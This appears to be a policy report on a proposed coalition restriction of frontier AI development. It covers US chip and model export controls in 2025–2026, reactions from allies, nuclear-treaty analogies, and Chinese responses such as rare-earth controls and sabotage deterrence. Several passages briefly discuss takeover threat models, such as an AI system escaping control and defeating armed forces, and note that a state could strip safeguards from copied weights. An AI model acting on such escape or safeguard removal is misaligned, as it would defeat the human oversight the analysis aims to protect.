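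If the slower rates in the table held, a middle-sized state with $100 million to spend would have to wait roughly two to two and a half years before it could train a system that costs $1 billion today. At the fastest rate, it would wait about seven months. Denying it chips could lengthen the wait. But if Chinese developers kept publishing their models at the present pace, the state could download a comparable system within about four to seven months of the original's first appearance in America. Running enough copies to automate AI research on a large scale would take much longer, because the state would still need thousands of chips.

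A non-state group with $1 million would have to wait about six to seven and a half years to train such a system at the slower rates, and 20 months at the fastest. A cult with Aum Shinrikyo's reported wealth could afford it sooner, but would have to hide a data centre from the police. Either group could download a published model as soon as a middle-sized state could, and might need only one copy for an attack. China could therefore delay terrorists by years if it stopped publishing dangerous models, which is more than the coalition could achieve by restricting chips alone.

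## Would allies and excluded states accept it?

The controls that last longest also need the most help from other countries. The Netherlands and Japan have to keep refusing to sell China their best chipmaking machines, and countries such as Malaysia have to find out who is renting or re-exporting American chips. A government that resents the rules may enforce them badly or stop enforcing them.

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued three measures that separated those it trusted with advanced AI from those it did not. None imposed the full restriction, but the reactions to them are the best evidence so far of how other governments would respond to it.

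### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published a rule that came close to this restriction. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups.

Companies from 18 partner countries could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow rules on resale and rental. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bureau would still normally refuse licences for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued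 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could buy a limited number of chips.

The bureau chose partners whose governments had taken steps to keep advanced technology out of the wrong hands, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Its list was broader than Carnegie's proposed club, since it definitely included France, Germany and Taiwan. But it left out 17 of the 27 members of the European Union and 19 of the 32 members of NATO, including Poland.

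The bureau set the limits in units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each scores about 15,800. A capped country could have 790 million units by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 of these chips. The bureau could double that for a government that gave Washington security assurances.

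A company that passed a detailed security review could exceed the national cap and install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in one capped country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep such clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. American cloud companies that wanted a single approval for data centres around the world had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the partner group.

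These caps would have preserved a lead without preventing the spread of any particular ability. At full speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three and a half weeks. The bureau expected models trained with that much computing to make dangerous activities significantly easier. A capped country with all its chips in one cluster could therefore have trained such a model, though the partners would probably have had better ones by then.

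The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bureau would normally refuse licences for recipients outside the partner group. The requirement covered even models that foreign companies trained abroad, if they used chips made with American technology. But a developer needed no licence to publish its weights openly. The bureau thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time, and it planned to exempt any unpublished model that was weaker than the best published one.

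Industry and American partners and allies protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As soon as it appeared, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners responsible for technology and trade, objected that it limited some member states' access to chips. They thought Washington should see Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The rule would also have interfered with trade within the EU's single market, because a German company that bought chips under the partner exemption would have had to promise not to pass them to a company in Poland without American approval.

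In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This did not help companies headquartered in China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that sellers still needed a licence to supply them anywhere in the world, because that requirement predated the rule.

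The protests show that governments object to being put in a lower group, but their objections may not be why the rule was dropped. American chip companies also opposed it, and the new administration had little attachment to its predecessor's last-minute policy. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether capped countries would have accepted the security conditions or turned to Chinese suppliers.

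### The letter of 12 June 2026

The second measure restricted the use of AI, not its development. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning from another company that its researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not block only foreigners, so it shut the models down worldwide.

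Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the government relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26, but only for Mythos 5. The letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another American developer said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The department ended the controls on Anthropic on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days.

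The letter allowed only American citizens and permanent residents to use the models, so a British intelligence analyst had no more right to use them than a Russian one. Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the core of almost every proposed coalition, yet the first exemption went to organisations in the United States. The department may simply have used the quickest legal instrument in an emergency, but that would hardly reassure allies, because an emergency is when they would most need access.

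The order also interfered with development inside the United States. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best models without a licence. A coalition that restricted access by nationality would hinder many of its own researchers in the same way. It would do better to vet individuals regardless of nationality, as governments already do for some secret work.

### Whether the letter was legal

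Mayer Brown identifies two grounds the department gave for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had controlled weights and source code, but never an AI model itself. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, which makes it a strange basis for barring Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the department some reason for concern, but it knows of no precedent for a licence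 requirement that covers every foreigner.

The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that makes the same point about AI, since the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a request to a model on an American server. Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access. The bill's supporters evidently thought the department needed new powers to do so.

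On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later without conceding that it lacked the authority, so it could issue a similar order again.

A coalition could avoid most of this dispute by controlling chips and the export of weights, where the department's powers are better established. But limiting the research tasks that foreign customers give to AI systems means regulating remote use, and Congress would probably have to grant that power explicitly.

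Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and have proportionate emergency powers, so that officials would have options between doing nothing and ordering a complete shutdown. He also wants the United States and its allies eventually to recognise one another's reviews. That could give allied governments some warning of a problem and a role in resolving it, neither of which they had in June.

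### The search for independence

Several allied governments treated the shutdown as proof that they depended too much on American companies. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on June 16 that France would adopt a model based on the technology of Mistral, a French AI company. He said France could not rely only on its partners' goodwill. He also announced that the domestic intelligence agency had picked the French company ChapsVision to replace Palantir, an American software company.

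France can't have made both decisions because of a letter sent four days earlier, since an intelligence agency takes far longer than that to choose a supplier. But the shutdown gave Lecornu a very good public argument for choices France was probably already making. He had little domestic opposition to fear, since the centrist presidential candidate Gabriel Attal and his far-left rival Jean-Luc Mélenchon were both calling for a stand against American dominance.

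The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the United States was treating Europe as an enemy. Kim adds that the British and Belgian governments expressed concern. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI scientist at the Canadian developer Cohere, reported more interest from foreign customers. Her claim is easy to believe, although Cohere competes with Anthropic and benefits from making it.

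Allies that want independence from the United States would find it hard to achieve. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia's chips. The European Commission has proposed "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but European companies do not make chips that could replace Nvidia's. Washington could therefore respond to a French attempt at independence by withholding the next generation of chips. Belfield proposes chips that stop working unless the authorities renew a digital permit, which would go further by allowing a shutdown like June's to reach machines that foreigners had already bought. After June, allies have good reason to refuse such chips unless they share control of the permits.

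But a government that only wants protection against a sudden shutdown can make do with a weaker model, kept on its own servers for emergencies. An open-weight model from China, only a few months behind the best public American one, would be good enough for many purposes, and neither Washington nor Beijing could turn it off. The government would still have to check the model for hidden flaws and for answers that follow the Chinese government's line.

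Insurance of this kind would not create many new frontier developers, so the June shutdown harmed the goal of the restriction less than the angry reactions suggest. It harmed American leverage more, because a customer with a working substitute has less to lose by refusing Washington's conditions.

The restriction would allow allies to build their own frontier models. If France chose to, supporters who think each additional developer adds danger would have to discourage it or accept the extra risk. Belfield's joint project could avoid this choice by letting France share in a frontier model without training another. But French leaders would be unlikely to join if the Americans could quickly cut off their access.

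### The rule of 19 November 2026

The third measure followed allegations of large-scale smuggling through Southeast Asia. It was mainly about China but put most of its new burdens on other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department would normally do this.

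The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre knowing that it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. A data centre that already does so has 90 days to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future supplies. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social networks are exempt.

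A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listed the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that score below 21,000 units, so the threshold must be more than 571 chips of either kind, which is consistent with the figure of 760. At the 2025 price of H100s, 760 comparable chips would have cost about $24 million.

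At full speed, 760 H200s would take more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a Chinese company could not train a frontier model while staying below the threshold. But the same chips could match the training run behind DeepSeek-R1 in about two months, and could also run many copies of a finished model. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau counts data centres together if their operator links them to work as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several connected buildings.

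The new rule is legally more cautious than the June letter. It regulates remote access through a condition on the chips, which may go to a data centre only if the centre will not rent too much of their computing power to certain customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the rule does not completely abandon the department's old view that remote access is not an export.

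The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise, but a Malaysian competitor will reasonably see it as commercial favouritism. Chinese buyers have been able to apply for H200 licences case by case since January, so Malaysian and Chinese companies now both need a licence for the same chip.

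The bureau warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. It also formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, including its special category for model weights. That rule had resembled the restriction more than any other, and its replacement concentrated on computing power.

The first official reactions were cooperative. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore said it respected the law and began discussing the details with Washington. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a stop on the way to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking businesses about its effects. Indonesian officials had already raided a company's office for an inquiry the FBI had requested.

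These statements came within a day or so of the announcement, so they are weak evidence of what the governments will do in a year. The governments all had reason to avoid a quarrel with a country that was threatening their exports and chip supply. Threats can make a government promise to inspect data centres, but it is much harder to make it inspect them well. An official who thinks the rule mainly protects American cloud companies has little reason to investigate a suspected front company.

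### How often the line moved

The three measures put the same countries in very different positions. The table compares them, excluding data centres that serve large Chinese customers. The January 2025 rule never took effect, and the June 2026 letter was in force for 18 days.

| Countries | Chips under the January 2025 rule | Anthropic's two models under the June 2026 letter | Chips under the November 2026 rule |
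|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | No cap | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Poland and India | Capped | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Capped | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Singapore and Brazil | Capped | Licence needed | Licence needed unless the buyer is American-owned |

A Singaporean company that began planning a data centre in 2024 would have seen the US government announce a cap, abandon it four months later, and introduce a licence requirement 18 months after that. Data centres take years to build and pay for, so rules that change this often can drive away business even when each version is reasonable.

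A lasting coalition would have to offer partners more stability than the Diffusion Rule did. The United States set that rule's partner list by regulation, without an agreement with the partners, so the next administration could drop it. A treaty would be harder to abandon and would also bind the United States, but it would take longer to negotiate, which is a drawback for anyone who expects automated AI research within a year or two.

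### What the nuclear treaty offered

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, reserves nuclear weapons for five states, yet almost every country has joined it.

States that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty received several things in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises them help with it. Article VI commits all members, including the five with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Inspections gave each state some assurance that its neighbours were also keeping their promises. Many states also had an American or Soviet security guarantee, through alliances rather than the treaty. Members could leave with three months' notice, and the treaty was originally to last 25 years, though in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

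The nuclear states have kept some of these promises better than others. They have helped many countries build reactors, but none of the five has disarmed. Frustrated, 122 countries voted in 2017 for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members seem to value their neighbours' restraint enough to put up with the inequality.

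India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its leaders objected to permanently dividing countries into those that may have the bomb and those that may not, and Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" after India's 1998 tests. Ten years later, the main nuclear exporters gave India an exemption that let it buy civilian reactors and fuel without joining. Brazil had similar objections and joined only in 1998. Carnegie's club would deny both countries the means to develop frontier AI, and their governments would probably see that the same objection applies.

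### What an AI bargain could offer

An AI version of Article IV could guarantee excluded states the use of advanced models, as well as the training and computing capacity that O'Keefe proposes. An equivalent of Article VI would commit the coalition to limit its own development, or to open its membership as safety improved. The coalition might also promise not to use its systems to attack or coerce states that agreed to stay out. That promise would be hard to verify, because AI-assisted spying can leave few traces.

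The most important benefit of the nuclear treaty has been assurance about one's neighbours, which would be much harder to provide under an agreement that excluded China. Washington and Moscow both supported the nuclear treaty and pressed their own allies to sign it. India might give up frontier development more willingly if Pakistan did the same, but Pakistan could get help from China, which would not be bound by a coalition's restriction. India would therefore have to trust the coalition while its rivals could still seek help elsewhere.

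Most states have far more use for advanced AI than they had for nuclear weapons, so compensation for forgoing it would have to be worth more and arrive sooner.

Governments have also asked for different things. In its 2025 protest, the EU wanted chips for all its members. At the Paris AI summit that February, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said AI governance should include access for everybody, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data are scarcest. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, objected to the concentration of control itself, telling the United Nations in September 2024 that a few people and companies, in even fewer countries, were coming to dominate AI.

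The Gulf states have concentrated on making deals. In May 2025, the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule and announced a plan with the United Arab Emirates for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Belfield expects a frontier training run to need that much power in 2030. The Emirates gained, through negotiation, the prospect of hosting infrastructure that Carnegie's club would have kept out of the country.

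If the coalition refuses these governments, it could lose their help with safety. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that the Emirates and India were tentatively taking part in international work on AI safety, and warned that they might stop if Washington cut their access to models and computing power. The United States would then know less about data centres it could no longer supervise through its exports.

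### Sharing the benefits without the means

Supporters of the restriction reply that a country can enjoy most of the benefits of AI without developing it. A hospital in São Paulo needs a model that reads scans accurately, and who trained the model makes little difference to the patients. The Diffusion Rule followed this logic by controlling chips and weights while putting no new limits on using even the most advanced models over the internet. The bureau argued that controlling where weights and large clusters were located would let the rest of the world keep using what they produced.

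This answers Modi's concern about access well, provided the coalition also helps poorer countries pay for the service and adapt it to their languages. It answers Lula's concern much less well, because a country that receives excellent AI from abroad still has no control over it. The profits and the most skilled jobs would also stay mainly in the coalition. Money could compensate for some of that, as O'Keefe suggests, but no coalition has yet offered a specific share.

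The June letter weakened the reply further by showing that the United States could withdraw access overnight, even from its closest allies. After that, a promise of permanent access would need a practical guarantee. The coalition could store copies of the weights in the customer's country, so that the service would continue even if the United States tried to shut it off. But the coalition would then have less control over how the country used the model, because a government that controls the machines might copy the weights, remove their safeguards and use the model for its own AI research.

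This problem is manageable for allies inside the coalition, since they are supposed to have the technology. Britain and France could hold copies of the most advanced models in well-guarded data centres, as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. The coalition could offer India or Brazil a contract with several suppliers in different member countries, under a rule that no government could cut off access alone. A shutdown might require the agreement of, say, three of five designated members, though a model that was actively helping an attack could be suspended briefly without it. India would still depend on foreigners, but a letter from one cabinet secretary could not end its access. Washington would have to give up some of the freedom it used in June. Without that concession, excluded states have little reason to believe that access will last.

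## How would China and other rivals respond?

A rival such as China could speed up its own AI work, steal what it cannot buy, withhold goods that the United States and its allies need, sabotage or openly attack their laboratories, or bargain. China is already building its own chip industry, has used its control of minerals to get an American export rule suspended, and has agreed to hold talks on AI. Sabotage and open attack are still only predictions, but they would do the most damage, and there is more reason to expect them the better the restriction works.

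### How protection comes to look like a threat

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, a rival cannot be sure the action is only defensive, and the rival's response leaves both less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Advanced AI may meet both conditions. The same model can find flaws in a country's own software or in another country's. Rendall and colleagues also cite fears that AI could locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers a country needs to retaliate after a nuclear strike.

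Supporters of the restriction have sometimes described aims that Chinese officials would see as going beyond defence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies would achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese strategists know that history too. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls that when he told a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

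Chinese suspicion extends even to American proposals to slow down AI development. Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all called for slower progress in September 2026. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. A foreign ministry spokesman called the debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Such statements are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants people to hear than of what its leaders think. But if those leaders do suspect that a slowdown is a trick, they would probably not believe that a chip embargo is about safety.

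Washington could make a protective purpose more credible to Beijing by accepting limits at home. A chip embargo is weak evidence of that purpose because it costs the United States only some sales, so a government seeking to dominate China would impose one too. A cap on the largest American training runs, which the restriction does not include, would be better evidence because it would slow AI development that such a government would want to speed up.

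### Building chips and withholding minerals

China set up a national fund in 2014 to build its own chip industry, eight years before the United States restricted its access to AI chips. The fund's third round, in May 2024, came to 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. American controls have probably sped up this effort.

Practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the international leaders, and one called them "less than H100", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. The coalition could therefore seriously hinder them for now by cutting off that access, but this would give every Chinese laboratory a much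 stronger reason to make Huawei's chips work.

China's most effective response so far has been to withhold rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and precision machinery. On September 29, 2025, Washington widened its trade blacklist to cover companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China answered on October 9 with new controls, under which foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to re-export products containing Chinese rare earths, even between two other countries. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* summarises the view of Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, that this was a moderate reply to the American rule. The coalition's strongest control point, the most advanced lithography machines, depends partly on Chinese materials. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, was bracing for disruption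 and lobbying its own government and Washington, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s new restriction on rare earths*.

The timing of China's rare earth controls gave it leverage before a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 16 October 2025* (2025). On October 30, Washington suspended its month-old ownership rule and China paused the rare earth controls, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). By December Trump was offering China H200 chips, and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the shift in US chip controls to fear of trade disruption. Nvidia also wanted those sales, so rare earths may be only part of the explanation.

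Coalition members could weaken this threat by opening their own mines and refineries. That takes years, and supporters of the restriction expect the decisive period to come sooner.

### Does a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence refute it. They attribute two assumptions to its advocates: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if both are true, without defending either.

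The American advantage would be decisive only if AI abilities jumped very quickly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress, and if the system could overcome nuclear deterrence. China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China failed to notice the project's importance, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. But the argument for racing assumes that China would notice the project's importance, and data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. If China had a real chance of winning, the United States might lose the race.

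An American victory would also endanger the United States, because an AI system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat American forces too if it escaped control. A rapid jump in capability would make the American advantage decisive, but it would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman add that such power could undermine democracy in the United States.

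One paper concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. The table gives invented values for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 8 | 2 |

With these values, the United States does better by holding back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections that raised its confidence above that level would be enough to prevent a race. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the United States would do better by racing no matter what China did. In that situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need penalties for cheating as well as inspections.

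The dispute is largely about whether winning the race alone is better than shared restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it is worse, because the winner must survive the risks of war and loss of control. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, though, and someone who put it at 1% and expected China to back down might reasonably choose to race. Their argument still makes it hard to claim both that superintelligence would overwhelm every rival and that those rivals would wait for it without acting.

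A government that puts survival first might also decide that attacking the United States is the greater danger. Katzke and Futerman reply that it might try a limited attack, using hackers or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the conflict small. That is possible, but the country's survival would then depend on the United States choosing not to escalate.

Their optimism about inspections seems less justified. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. But in 2026 Anthropic was using Claude to write most of its code while also selling it to ordinary businesses, and the same data centre can serve customers and run research experiments at different times of day. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection, see military and civilian AI as far more closely integrated.

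The argument also applies only to some versions of the restriction. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. China would have little reason to attack if it believed that the coalition wanted only a few extra months to protect its hospitals and power grids.

Rendall and colleagues give a similar warning without assuming that AI could disarm a nuclear power. A state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A government could also enter a confrontation overconfident because it did not know that a secret cyberattack had disabled its weapons. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China into a race.

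### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of attack to deter great powers from trying to dominate the world through AI. Such an attempt threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails, since success would let one state overpower them and failure might release a system that nobody controls. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before either happens, by secretly sabotaging a training run or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think that something close to it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

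In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he puts a 60% chance on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying these gives the probabilities below.

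| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

These are one researcher's judgements. Raising each of his three estimates by ten percentage points would increase the chance that deterrence works from 25% to 39%, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 15%. The 17% is at least as important for policy. It includes both wars and milder cases in which American companies move their machines into hardened sites and continue their work.

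Detection is a weak point in the theory. Spies can probably find out what American laboratories are building, but Chinese leaders would also have to foresee what the system could do. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

China may also find it hard to time a response. It would have no time to act if AI improved too suddenly, and no need to if AI improved slowly enough for it to keep up. The United States could also add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter, and that China could begin with small cyberattacks to show what it would not tolerate.

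Willingness to escalate is harder to judge. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity: hacking, hired saboteurs, assassinations, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the country. He thinks attacks become much less likely as they become more severe. History supports this view. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands of nuclear weapons, so China would have good reason to prefer hacking that it could deny over an open attack on American data centres.

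Existing controls give the coalition a lead over China of perhaps three to seven months, so hacking that delayed the coalition by six months could be enough to erase that lead.

Tight security could make rivals more likely to attack. Delaney says that people who favour this kind of deterrence should want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of protection, so that rivals can see what they are doing and can disrupt a project without using missiles. A rival that can steal model weights also has less reason to attack, because it expects to catch up. Aschenbrenner's sealed laboratories would block these less violent responses. A coalition cannot leave its weights open to Chinese theft, because criminals would steal them too, but it could guard them closely and let foreign inspectors see how large its training runs were.

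Russia might also respond this way. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no realistic chance of catching up. Katzke and Futerman mention that Russian military planners have recently discussed limited nuclear strikes. Even if an agreement satisfied China, Russia might not accept it.

### China's own controls

China officially opposes exclusive technology blocs. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, rejected "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese companies' open-weight models make these proposals more attractive, because a country outside the American coalition can download the models without anyone's permission.

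In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48"), which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft, but companies had to start registering certain exports immediately, including selling ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner and licensing it for use abroad.

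The draft is much milder towards open-weight models than an export ban would be. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet without a licence, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would require one. That licence could also be automatic if the Chinese company used its own cloud. By October 22 the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

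Officials had considered going further. In July they consulted companies about foreigners' ability to download model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, adds that they also discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still letting models flow abroad while making clear that it could stop them. That threat would be useful against an American coalition because its members and many of their start-ups have come to rely on cheap Chinese models.

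The draft is also the best evidence that China shares one of the restriction's aims. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology for finding software flaws. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use such technology to threaten China's security and everyone else's. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists other proposed bans, including one on core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, which is plainly meant to protect secrets.

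The effect on terrorists depends on how officials treat a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. According to the longer interview on the news site ifeng, the ministry has set specific technical criteria for most of the listed technologies. If such a model met the criteria for the banned malware technology, its developer could not publish it. Otherwise, the developer could get an automatic licence and release it worldwide.

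### What the two governments have put in writing

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Official talks on AI then stopped. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, and American officials hoped to set up a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. After repeated delays, the two governments instead fit AI into their trade talks before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

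The September summit produced matching texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House wanted the next exchange by November, and the Chinese text put it in November. Neither quoted passage commits either country to any limits. An incident channel could still be valuable, because a government that sees its networks failing needs to know quickly whether it is facing an attack or another country's escaped AI system.

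The leaders' own remarks differed more than their texts did. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). They confirmed that they would meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States.

Before the September meeting, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. The September texts do not provide for even that cooperation.

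### Would the restriction help to bring a deal?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think that pressure could produce a much bigger agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that Beijing will not sign a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to seek a deal that binds both countries, and to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get it. The obvious way to do that is to restrict China's access to chips.

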